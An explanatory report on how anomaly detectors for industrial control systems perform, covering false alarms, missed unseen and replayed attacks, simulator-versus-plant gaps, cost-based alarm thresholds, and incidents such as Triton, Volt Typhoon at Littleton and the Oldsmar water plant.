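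Adepu and Mathur report that their rule-based detector raised no false alarms during normal running of the plant after a 2017 event in which outside teams attacked it. A second version, which applies the same rules to the plant's central data store, also raised none. Koistinen and colleagues' neural detector raised several an hour on normal data recorded at the same plant in 2017. The rule for the balance of water in a tank is the same in January and July, so seasonal demand alone should not break it. The comparison is uneven, because the neural detector was not adjusted for the 2017 data, while Adepu and Mathur had tuned their thresholds by experiment and added rules after an earlier event.

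The record of no false alarms also depends on what counts as one. Some of the plant's valves occasionally failed, and a valve that opened too slowly could set off Water Defense. Adepu and Mathur did not count such alarms as false, because the process was behaving abnormally, but staff looking for intruders would still have to investigate them. The researchers also did not assess alarms from attack attempts that the event's judges had not scored. They caution that their rules could produce false alarms, particularly if incomplete or poorly tuned.

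Adepu and Mathur coded every rule by hand for SWaT, which has 42 sensors and actuators by their count. They consider this impractical for commercial plants with hundreds of devices or more. The rules cover only the physical process. Water Defense detected 10 of 18 attacks at the 2016 event and 21 of 31 in 2017. Six of the eight attacks it missed in 2016 broke no rules because they did not disturb the process while the researchers were observing it.

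## Which attacks go undetected?

Detectors most often miss attacks that leave the data looking normal, such as false readings within the usual range, replays of genuine readings, and changes in a quantity the detector doesn't measure. They do catch some attacks that were absent from their training data, usually those that resemble attacks they trained on or that produce values that never occur in normal operation.

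### Leaving an attack out of training

Researchers can imitate a new attack by removing a known one from the training data and checking whether the detector still flags it. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues did this in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), using a version of the gas-pipeline dataset described earlier. It contains 274,628 packets, about 22% of them from attacks. The 35 types of attack fall into seven categories: simple false readings, more elaborate false readings, commands that change the state of equipment, commands that change parameters, abnormal function codes, denial of service, and reconnaissance. A function code is the field in a Modbus message that specifies the kind of request, such as reading or writing a value.

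Kus and colleagues retrained three supervised detectors from earlier research. These were a random forest, a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between normal and attack examples, and an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that here processes a sequence of packets both forwards and backwards. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. In each round, they moved one whole category of attack from the training data to the test data. They then repeated the procedure for each of the 35 attack types.

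When parameter commands, state commands or denial of service attacks were missing from the training data, the forest and the recurrent network each caught less than 30% of the attacks in the missing category, compared with more than 90% when it was included. The forest's recall on parameter commands fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and the recurrent network's recall on state commands fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The support vector machine did 8 to 20 percentage points better on these three categories but worse on the other four.

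Attacks with abnormal function codes were the exception. Even when the training data contained no examples of them, the forest caught 100% and the recurrent network 99.9%, though the support vector machine caught only 54.1%. These attacks use function codes that never occur in the pipeline's normal traffic. Some of the reconnaissance attacks in the training data also use such codes, so the detectors had already been trained on unusual codes labelled as attacks.

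A second experiment supports this explanation. Kus and colleagues trained each detector on a single category and tested it on all the others. Recall was generally low, except between the two categories with unusual function codes and between the two with false readings. A forest trained only on simple false readings caught 55.0% of the elaborate ones. Adding the five remaining categories to its training data raised this to only 55.8%.

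The results also depend on how much the researchers leave out of the training data. Removing one of the 12 types of parameter command often made little difference, because another type in the training data changed the same value. When all 12 were removed, the forest could barely detect them. The difficulty of a published test on "unseen" attacks can therefore depend on whether closely related attacks remain in the training data.

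Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned signatures of known attacks rather than how the pipeline normally behaves. This is fair for these three detectors, but the data come from one small pipeline. All three also trained on labelled attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how an anomaly detector would perform. Precision barely changed when a category was left out, because a detector that raises no alarm on a new attack adds no false alarms. An evaluation can therefore easily miss the problem if it relies on precision.

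### Unseen attacks on ordinary networks

A more recent paper, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), tested four detectors on ordinary network traffic from the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, with exact duplicates removed. The detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network and a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models, here adapted to tables of features). Each detector's threshold was set so that about 1% of normal flows raised an alarm. When the training data included all six families of attack, every detector caught at least 99.9% of attack flows.

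Zaro then removed one attack family at a time from the training data and retrained the detectors. The table gives the share of the removed family's flows that each detector caught, averaged over five runs.

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed floods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
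| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four detectors caught the distributed floods, plausibly because the training data still included other denial-of-service attacks with similar traffic volumes. But when the neural networks were trained on distributed floods and not on the other denial-of-service attacks, they missed about 96% of those other attacks.

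Detection rates varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. The transformer caught 88.2% of the unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. These runs differed only in their random choices, such as which flows the program drew for training. The botnet and web-attack figures are also weak evidence because each run tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows.

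Anomaly detectors also missed most attacks. An isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of attack flows and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90. Detection rates were low despite the high AUROCs because normal traffic contains many odd but harmless flows. An attack can look more unusual than 95% of normal traffic and still fall below a threshold that 99% of normal traffic stays under. Similarly, XGBoost, a supervised detector, had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only a tenth of them.

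The tree-based detectors did considerably better when Zaro repeated the experiment on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The forest caught 83.3% of unseen attack flows on average and XGBoost 71.0%, while the convolutional network caught 28.5%. Both tree-based detectors caught at least 94% of unseen floods, other denial of service, password guessing and botnet traffic, but they missed many port scans and web attacks. In Alalawi's experiment on UNSW-NB15, XGBoost likewise caught nearly all of six attack types missing from training. Learned detectors can therefore catch attacks they did not train on, but the neural detectors missed most unseen attacks on both of Zaro's datasets.

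### From a simulated plant to a real one

Another weakness is that many tests of industrial detectors use simulated processes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared results from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used chemical plant simulator with 53 data channels, with results from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels.

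Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, took recordings of normal operation from both processes and altered selected readings or commands to imitate attacks. He used nine kinds of alteration, two of which had no equivalent on the simulator. The same procedure produced the alterations on both processes, scaled to each instrument's range. The main results are for the second of four severity levels. At this level, the altered values are often far from usual operation but always stay within the allowed range, so they would not trigger an ordinary limit alarm.

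Eleven detectors were tested. The four classical ones were Hotelling's T², principal component analysis (PCA), an isolation forest and a detector of abrupt changes. The first two are based on the channels' usual levels and the correlations between them, and PCA works like the linear autoencoder in the earlier example. The two neural detectors were an autoencoder and an LSTM that predicts upcoming readings. The other five modelled dependencies or causal relations between channels. Blakely set the alarm budget at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day.

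The table shows the best recall in the neural and classical groups for the seven alterations that both processes share.

| Effect on the data | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with gaps | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Growing instability in a control loop | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
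| Linked readings shifted together | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oscillation in flow readings | 0.34 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Small, plausible setpoint changes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the simulator, the better neural detector reached a recall of at least 0.79 on three of the seven alterations. On the plant, neither neural detector's recall exceeded 0.12 on any alteration, including the two that the simulator lacked. Of the alterations that the classical detectors caught in simulation, they missed only the flow oscillation on the plant. Among detectors based on dependencies between channels, the best recall was at least 0.84 on five alterations in simulation, but on the plant it exceeded 0.02 only for the loss of sensor precision.

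High recall on the simulator did not predict high recall on the plant. This doesn't show that a trained model fails when moved from one to the other, because each detector was trained on normal data from the process on which it was tested. The two processes also differ in much more than whether they are real, so the experiment can't establish that simulation itself caused the gap.

Other features of the design affect the comparison between neural and classical methods. The test windows lay inside the training period, and neural networks can fit their training data more closely than simpler methods can. Blakely did not measure how this affected the results. The classical column shows the best of four detectors, while the neural column shows the best of only two. Blakely used the same configuration of each detector on both processes and did not tune the neural networks' settings, though tuning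 might have improved them. Nearly all of the plant's record came from steady operation. Blakely expects neural networks to do relatively better during start-up, shutdown and other transitions, when a fixed statistical model describes normal operation less well.

Recall is measured per sample rather than per attack, which matters most for the neural detectors. If a detector judges 120 samples during an hour-long attack, it still raises about 14 alarms at 12% recall, but only about one at 1% recall, which staff could easily dismiss as one of the day's false alarms.

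A benchmark on another real plant found a similar gap between simulation and reality, but its results favoured neural methods. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on a small distillation plant in Germany. The anomalies were process faults such as clogging, overheating and faulty instruments, not attacks. The average F1 was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and 0.532 across three sets of recordings from the plant, where no method exceeded 0.718.

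Even 0.532 may overstate how well the methods work. Faults made up between 25% and 41% of the test data, so flagging every sample would give an ordinary F1 of 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the recording. Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on how far alarms and faults overlap in time, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the methods may be only slightly better than flagging everything. The simulator scores are also suspect. Hartung and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an untrained neural network can exceed 0.93 on that simulator.

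On the distillation plant, the best deep-learning method for each recording averaged an F1 of 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best classical one. Hartung and colleagues chose settings for each method separately, had many more deep methods to choose from, and did not limit false alarms to a fixed rate. Any of these differences could explain why their ranking contradicts Blakely's. Both studies give reason to distrust simulator scores, but they don't settle which kind of detector is better on a real plant.

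### Weak evidence or a bad threshold?

A detector may miss an attack because its inputs contain no evidence of it, or because an outdated description of normal operation or a badly placed threshold prevents a useful alarm despite the evidence. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for five detectors on three industrial test beds: the SWaT water-treatment plant, the WADI water-distribution system, and HAI, which combines real controllers with simulated equipment.

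Each of the five detectors compares readings with what it expects and produces a list of differences, r. Shi and colleagues converted this list into one score:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here μ is the average of the differences in normal training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they move together. For a single sensor, the formula reduces to half the square of the z-score. A small departure in a normally steady reading can therefore count for more than a large one in a noisy reading.

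The researchers compared three arrangements on SWaT. The first kept the threshold from training. The second recalculated only the threshold, using the preceding hours of operation. The third also updated μ and Σ, but paused updating when there were many alarms, to reduce the risk of learning from an attack. Each cell gives recall followed by the false-positive rate.

| Detector | Threshold from training | Threshold updated | Threshold, μ and Σ updated |
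|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

The first four are neural detectors. With their original thresholds, they flagged about four fifths of normal operation, so their high recall was of little use. NSIBF improved greatly with a new threshold alone, so the threshold was its main problem. FuSAGNet also needed a new description of normal operation. TranAD improved with neither, because it scored attacks no higher than normal operation, with an AUROC of 0.43. A single long attack accounts for part of this result.

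GeCo, which builds a model of the process automatically from normal data, worked best without any update. It caught 68.8% of attack samples at a false-positive rate of 1.3%, one of the better results on this plant. After an update, it missed almost all of them. Shi and colleagues warn that updates can absorb a long attack into the description of normal operation, so a detector that keeps learning can stop flagging an attack it first caught. SWaT contains one attack that lasts ten hours.

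All five detectors ranked attacks above normal data fairly well on HAI without updates, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.91. When the researchers used the test labels to set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, recall ranged from 52% to 72%. But some attacks were almost impossible to detect despite the good overall scores. GDN's AUROC was 0.89 over all attacks, but ranged from 0.25 to 0.999 across 50 separate attack periods. An AUROC of 0.25 means that GDN usually rated the attack as more normal than the normal data.

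A model that predicted normal operation more accurately did not always detect more attacks. Shi and colleagues adjusted GDN so that its prediction error on normal HAI data fell by 27%. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall fell from 67% to 50% when they recalculated μ and Σ for the adjusted model, but rose to 72% when they kept the original values. A developer who monitored only the prediction error would not have known whether recall would rise or fall.

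### Changes within the normal range

The gas-pipeline data show how false readings can escape detection. Three types of simple false-reading attack share the description "Random Value Attacks". When Kus and colleagues left them out of training one at a time, all three detectors still caught the first and third but missed many examples of the second. The first and third replaced the pressure reading with values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while the second mostly used values within the system's normal range, such as 7.52.

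Suppose that normal pressures lie between 4 and 10, and that the false readings in a detector's training data are all either 0 or astronomically large. The detector can separate the two groups perfectly with a simple rule:

flag the reading if pressure < 2 or pressure > 1,000

The detector does not flag the reading of 7.52. As with a shortcut, nothing in training pushes the detector towards a subtler rule. To detect that 7.52 is false, it would have to compare the reading with other information, such as the previous pressure or whether the pump is running. If the pressure was 5.1 a second ago and the pump is off, a sudden 7.52 is suspicious even though the value is ordinary.

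This would explain why, in the second experiment, a forest trained only on false readings within the normal range also caught many of the more obvious ones, while a forest trained on the obvious ones did not catch those within the range. Kus and colleagues consider it plausible that learning the harder distinction also covers the easier one, but they did not examine the detectors' internal rules to confirm this.

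Slow changes pose a related problem because each reading may differ only slightly from the last. In an early presentation of the sodium-loop project, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely (2026) proposed that even well-tuned detectors would miss individually acceptable changes that add up to a significant one. The later results only partly support this. On the plant, the neural detectors flagged at most 10% of samples affected by sensor drift, but the best classical detector flagged nearly all of them. A change that stays within every instrument's limits can still be detectable if it breaks the usual relations between instruments.

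Small changes are harder to detect in real plants than in simulators because real sensors are noisier. Hartung and colleagues put sensor noise at roughly 0.1% in the Tennessee Eastman simulator and 0.5% to 2% in their plant. If these figures are standard deviations, a 1% drift is ten standard deviations in the simulator but only half to two in the plant. A detector that judged single readings against a threshold of three standard deviations would flag the drift immediately in the simulator and usually miss it in the plant.

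Control systems can hide a change as well. Suppose a pipe at the waterworks slowly clogs, and a controller opens a valve further to keep the flow constant. The flow meter continues to show the right value, and the only sign of trouble is the valve's position, so a detector that receives only the flow readings would miss the clog. Hartung and colleagues found that faults in their plant often appeared first in such control actions. An attack whose effects the controller can compensate for would probably go undetected in the same way, but Blakely's experiment did not test this, because a controller cannot respond to changes made to a recording afterwards.

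### Replayed readings

A replay attack replaces current readings with earlier ones, so the data show a past period of normal operation while the process may be doing something else. No group of detectors in Blakely's experiment detected it on either process, with the best recall rounding to 0.00.

If a detector scores each window of readings using only the readings in it, it cannot detect replayed windows better than chance. When an attacker replays a complete earlier window, the detector gives it the same score as it did when the readings were genuine. A detector that flagged 0.1% of normal windows will therefore flag about 0.1% of replayed ones. Changing the threshold does not help, because recall on replays stays about equal to the false-positive rate.

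The reasoning holds only if the replay covers everything the detector uses. If some channels remain live, they may contradict the replayed ones, and the readings may jump when the replay begins or ends. Detectors that model relations between channels could in principle detect such contradictions, but those in Blakely's experiment did not, possibly because both processes were running steadily and one hour's readings looked much like another's.

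Information that the replay cannot reproduce would help more. If an operator raises the pump's target pressure from 5 bar to 6 while the detector receives replayed readings from the day before, the pressure will appear to stay at 5. That lack of response is suspicious, even though every reading is genuine. A separate sensor that reports over a different connection could also expose the replay by showing the actual pressure. A detector that scores only the replayed readings has neither clue.

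### Quantities the detector does not measure

Some attacks cause large changes in the data but none in the quantity from which a detector computes its score. The classical detector of abrupt changes in Blakely's experiment scores how fast readings change and how much they vary. If an attack adds a constant c to every reading, the difference between one reading and the next is

(x(t + 1) + c) − (x(t) + c) = x(t + 1) − x(t)

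The constant cancels out, so the detector's input changes only at the moment the shift begins. When linked readings on the plant shifted together in this way, the detector's AUROC was 0.500, the same as chance, and increasing the severity did not raise it.

The same detector did even worse on frozen sensors. A working sensor always fluctuates a little, while a frozen one stays at a fixed value, so the detector tended to rank the steadier frozen readings as less suspicious than genuine ones (AUROC about 0.44). Methods that compare levels did much better, with AUROCs of 1.000 for PCA and 0.965 for the autoencoder. At the 0.1% alarm budget, however, the autoencoder, the better neural detector, still flagged only about 10% of the affected samples at the second level of severity. Although it measured the right quantity, it scored most of those samples no higher than the most unusual normal readings.

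The choice of inputs can create the same problem before any scoring begins. Four of Blakely's detectors received only 20 to 30 channels because their calculations would otherwise have taken too long. They cannot flag an attack that alters only an instrument outside that selection. Similarly, a flow-based detector cannot flag an attack that changes only the value inside a command, as in the earlier pump example. A detector that receives only process readings cannot catch a network scan that leaves the process undisturbed.

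Averages hide these gaps because another detector may catch exactly the attacks that the first one misses. *Poster* (2026), a short comparison of four industrial detectors on data from a water test bed, found that the best detector varied by attack. The four used different information, such as packet timing, broader communication patterns and the state of the physical process. In Blakely's experiment, too, the ranking of detectors changed more between two kinds of attack on the same process than between the simulator and the plant. A second detector that measures the same quantity as the first may therefore add little, while a simple one that measures something different could close a gap completely.

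## What do missed attacks and false alarms cost in critical infrastructure?

A missed attack on an office network usually leads to lost money or data, but on a network that runs a refinery or a waterworks, it can also injure people. False alarms can do harm there too, because operators who stop a process to investigate may cut off a town's water or a factory's output. Several documented incidents show the harm each error can do, though as far as anyone has reported, no neural detector caused any of them.

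### What sets these sites apart

An intruder who controls industrial equipment may be able to make it overheat, overflow or release toxic gas. Many plants therefore have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. In 2017, malware called Triton attacked such a system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), people could have died if the system had failed to shut the plant down in an emergency.

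These sites also need to keep running. If a detector flags an office laptop, staff can disconnect it and hand out another. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, quotes John Strand, who owns a security consultancy, as saying that operators can't isolate some older industrial systems without serious operational problems. The need to keep running also limits the training data, because engineers can't rehearse attacks on a plant that is supplying customers.

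Equipment that stays in place for decades makes unfamiliar input more likely, since sensors age and staff replace parts of the plant at different times. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, government guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists drifting process models among the risks of using AI in such plants. Old equipment also makes missed attacks more dangerous. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers that Triton attacked, fixed the weakness in a new version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. Operators who can't install a fix depend more heavily on detection.

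Each site's process is different. Even two waterworks with the same pump have different pipes, tanks and daily demand. Attacks can be just as specific. Triton's developers built it for one controller model and a small range of firmware versions.

Finally, there are almost no recorded attacks to learn from. The FBI describes Triton as the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life, so no supervised detector could have trained on an earlier example. The shortage also prevents anyone from measuring a detector's recall on such attacks precisely, or saying how often a particular plant should expect one.

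### Does regular traffic make up for this?

Some defenders expect industrial networks to be easier to protect than office networks, because industrial traffic is so regular that almost anything an intruder does should stand out, as the scan and the flood did on the factory line. Josh DeTerra, an engineer at a utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, makes a similar point in a case study by Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. He found it very useful to see which addresses "should or shouldn't be talking to each other".

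This argument is sound when an attack adds connections or commands that normal operation never produces, and when the detector was trained on data from the site it monitors. It is much weaker for attacks that replay readings or make changes within the normal range, and during maintenance or start-up.

It also depends on industrial traffic being separate from other traffic. At Littleton, Dragos found office and industrial traffic mixed on the same network, which removes much of the advantage.

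### Triton: an attack taken for a fault

Triton caused two shutdowns at the Saudi plant, in June and August 2017, and nobody recognised the first shutdown as an attack. Julian Gutmanis, who responded to the second, described both in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). In June, a safety system went offline on a Saturday evening, when few engineers were at work. Gutmanis said that Schneider Electric examined the equipment and dealt with what it thought was a mechanical failure.

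Schneider Electric disputes part of this account. It told Dark Reading that the plant had removed the system's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in the United States. It said it found no fault in the components but could no longer tell whether an attack had caused the failure, because cutting the processors' power had cleared their memory.

On either account, the attackers gained two more months in the network and ran their programs several more times. The August shutdown, which affected six controllers, exposed the attackers. Gutmanis said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that each outage lasted about a week and cost the plant heavily in lost production. The worst case would have been a release of hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas.

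According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant in a safe state. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the attackers had designed the malware to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. If the malware had worked as intended, a detector that relied on the safety system's own reports might have received no sign of trouble.

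Gutmanis's team found remote sessions from the office network to the engineers' workstations, and the plant's antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool. A detector trained on the plant's usual connections could plausibly have flagged the sessions too. But the antivirus alarm had not led anyone to remove the attackers, so another alarm would have helped only if someone had connected it with the outage.

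### Littleton: a long, quiet intrusion

Littleton's public utility supplies electricity to two small towns and water to one of them. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, entered its network in February 2023. According to CyberInsider's *Chinese state hackers maintained year-long access to U.S. electric utility network*, the utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI that November. The attackers had access for more than 300 days in all.

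The attackers were collecting information about the utility's OT. Dragos found traces of them moving between machines "close to the utility's OT" through ordinary file-sharing and remote-desktop connections. Administrators use the same connections every day, so this is a good example of an attack that resembles normal data. Joe Slowik of the research organisation MITRE says in its *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* that the group's avoidance of custom tools affects how defenders can detect it.

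The intrusion caused no reported physical damage. MITRE credits the utility's segmented network with keeping the attackers out of the OT network, although this seems somewhat inconsistent with the mixed traffic that Dragos describes. The utility had to remove the attackers and redesign its network to make what they had learned less useful. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) reports Dragos's view that the intrusion was part of a wider Chinese effort to gain positions inside US infrastructure. If so, most of the potential harm would come from a later attack that uses the stolen information.

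A long intrusion can also spoil the training data of an anomaly detector. If Littleton had recorded its "normal" traffic in the summer of 2023, the recordings would have included the intruders' traffic. The intruders at the Saudi plant stayed longer. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told Dark Reading that they had been in the plant's network since 2014.

### Three alarms that were wrong or doubtful

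In November 2011, a pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. Someone checked the logs and found that a user had connected to the control system from a Russian address five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported a cyber intrusion, and the story became national news as possibly the first destructive foreign attack on a US water system. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security investigated and found no evidence of an intrusion. The user was Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had logged in at the district's request while on holiday in Russia, and who told *Wired* that one phone call would have cleared up the matter.

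An anomaly detector could easily have made the same mistake, because a login from Russia was unusual for that network and flow records don't contain a contractor's travel plans.

The Burlington Electric Department, a Vermont utility, had a similar false alarm in December 2016. The US government had just published technical signs of Russian hacking, including a list of internet addresses, and the utility found that one of its laptops had connected to a listed address. The *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The laptop was not connected to the grid's control systems, and the newspaper corrected its story. It later reported that an employee had triggered the alert by checking a Yahoo email account.

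Lists of suspicious addresses can still flag harmless services. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists addresses tied to recent attacks but warns that some may now belong to harmless services. It advises organisations to check the addresses against current evidence before blocking any.

The facts are less clear in Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021, an operator at the city's water plant saw the cursor move on a screen and the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator immediately changed it back. The county sheriff announced a hack, and for years people cited Oldsmar as a leading example of an attack on a water system. In 2023, Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably made a mistake. The FBI said it could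 not confirm a targeted intrusion.

Even if no intruder was involved, an alarm on that setting would have been useful, because the value was dangerous whoever entered it. Restoring the old value took little effort and was right in either case. The conclusion about who had changed it did the harm. Doubtful cases like this one also distort the record of past attacks, which is already very small, and anyone who estimates a base rate from that record will repeat the error.

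### Putting a price on each error

These costs determine where an operator should set a detector's threshold. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, given the detector's score. Let A be the cost of acting on an alarm, for example by shutting down, and M the cost of a missed attack. Suppose that acting in time prevents all the damage. Acting then costs A whether or not the attack is real, while waiting costs pM on average. It is cheaper to act when

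p > A / M

If a shutdown costs $100,000 and a missed attack costs $10 million, the operator should shut down whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1%. This policy can be the cheapest even if nearly all of the shutdowns turn out to be needless.

To see how the threshold on the score moves, take the bell curves used earlier, in which normal data score 0 on average and attacks score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the detector gives one verdict a day and that the base rate π is one day in 1,000, or about one attack every three years. A score of t is e^(3t − 4.5) times as likely on an attack day as on a normal one. Combining this with the base rate and setting p equal to A / M gives the cheapest threshold:

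t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[ (1 − π) / π × A / (M − A) ]

The amounts in the table are invented.

| Response to an alarm | Cost of acting | Cost of a missed attack | Best threshold | Recall | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check | $500 | $10 million | 0.50 | 99% | 112 |
| Shutdown | $100,000 | $10 million | 2.27 | 77% | 4 |
| Shutdown | $1 million | $10 million | 3.07 | 47% | 0.4 |
| Shutdown | $100,000 | $100 million | 1.50 | 93% | 24 |

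The same detector should therefore catch almost every attack at one plant and fewer than half at another. The best threshold rises from 2.27 to 3.07 if a shutdown costs ten times as much, and falls from 2.27 to 1.50 if a missed attack does. Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 ignores both costs.

Without a detector, attacks would cost this plant an average of $3.65 million a year. Automatic shutdowns at the threshold of 2.27 reduce the total to about $1.3 million. If a change in normal operation raises the normal scores by 1, as in the earlier example, the plant has 37 needless shutdowns a year instead of four. Its total cost then rises to about $4.6 million, which is more than it would lose with no detector.

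If an alarm only sends someone to check, the same change costs far less. Needless checks rise from 112 to 252 a year, which adds about $70,000. This assumes that staff always recognise a real attack and stop it in time. The first Triton outage shows that they may not, and the alarm fatigue described earlier makes them less likely to do so as checks increase.

### When software acts on the alarm

Researchers are now building systems that respond to intrusions without waiting for staff. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to defend a software replica of a small plant with two water tanks, two controllers and three supervisory computers. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the network's segments, one for each supervisory computer and one for each controller. It can do nothing, reset one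 computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and passwords, which can temporarily interrupt operations.

The agent can't observe the attacker directly, so its best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network, such as which computers the attacker has entered, and updates them with each new set of counts. A small neural network turns these guesses into a decision. Le and Stadler trained the agent in a simulation and tested it on the replica against three attackers, which differed in how directly they went for the tanks and how they reacted to resets. The agent did almost as well as one with full knowledge of the attack.

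How readily it resets processes and computers depends on penalties that the researchers chose. The penalty is 10 points for each 30-second step with a tampered process, 3 for resetting a process and 2 for resetting a computer. Over a single step, resetting a process is worthwhile if the probability of tampering exceeds 3/10, or 30%. If the tampering would otherwise last ten steps, the threshold falls to 3%. At a plant where a reset ruins a batch of product, the penalty for resetting a process might need to be 30 points instead of 3, which would raise the ten-step threshold back to 30%. Poorly chosen penalties could therefore cause as many needless resets as errors in detection.

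Unfamiliar traffic is a serious risk for such an agent. Le and Stadler recorded 14 days of traffic on the replica and estimated how the packet counts depend on what the attacker is doing. A full model would also have covered the state of the network and the defender's actions, but that would have required about 100 million measurements, and they had 40,000. If normal traffic at a real plant grew because of new equipment, the agent would tend to attribute the growth to an attacker, because its model includes no other cause. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent also depends on a model of the attacker to update its guesses.

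Le and Stadler did not study how the agent would perform with other network layouts or attacks, and they left operational safety to future work. They plan to test the agent on an industrial test bed. Their results show that automatic response can work when the traffic and the attacker match the model, but this is weak support for letting the agent reboot a live process.

There is also a strong argument for automation, because people may respond too slowly. The FBI now recommends that organisations automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, and have staff review it afterwards. This advice is easiest to follow on the office side of a plant, where a mistaken action can be reversed with little disruption. Revoking a remote user's password by mistake might delay a contractor for an hour, but isolating a pump controller could stop the pump, so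 under the cost formula, isolating the controller requires much stronger evidence.

### The threat in late 2026

In a notice of 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The notice calls the technology "super intelligence", a term US agencies use under an executive order (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Skinner also reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure operators.

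The FBI named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The activity it describes mostly involves login pages, cloud services and stolen credentials, so it is better evidence of how attackers break into organisations than of attacks on pumps or turbines. Plant operators still have reason to worry, because the Triton attackers reached the safety system through the office network.

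The attacks are also fast. ARTEX, one of the tools involved, runs many stages of an intrusion automatically. According to an FBI alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some attackers who used it gained privileged access in under three hours. The alert lists energy and manufacturing among the targets. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models in a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen went from a breach at the edge of the network to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models met every objective in eight scenarios. The laboratory was isolated, so the test does not show how often such attacks would succeed against a defended plant.

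Defenders are much slower. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a 2026 survey of 696 industrial practitioners by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. About a third of respondents reported an incident in the past year, 1.7 times the 2025 rate, and 72% of the incidents caused downtime. Staff caught only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in the two previous years. Dedicated industrial detection platforms found 38% of the incidents, more than any other method, so detection has value even though much of it comes late.

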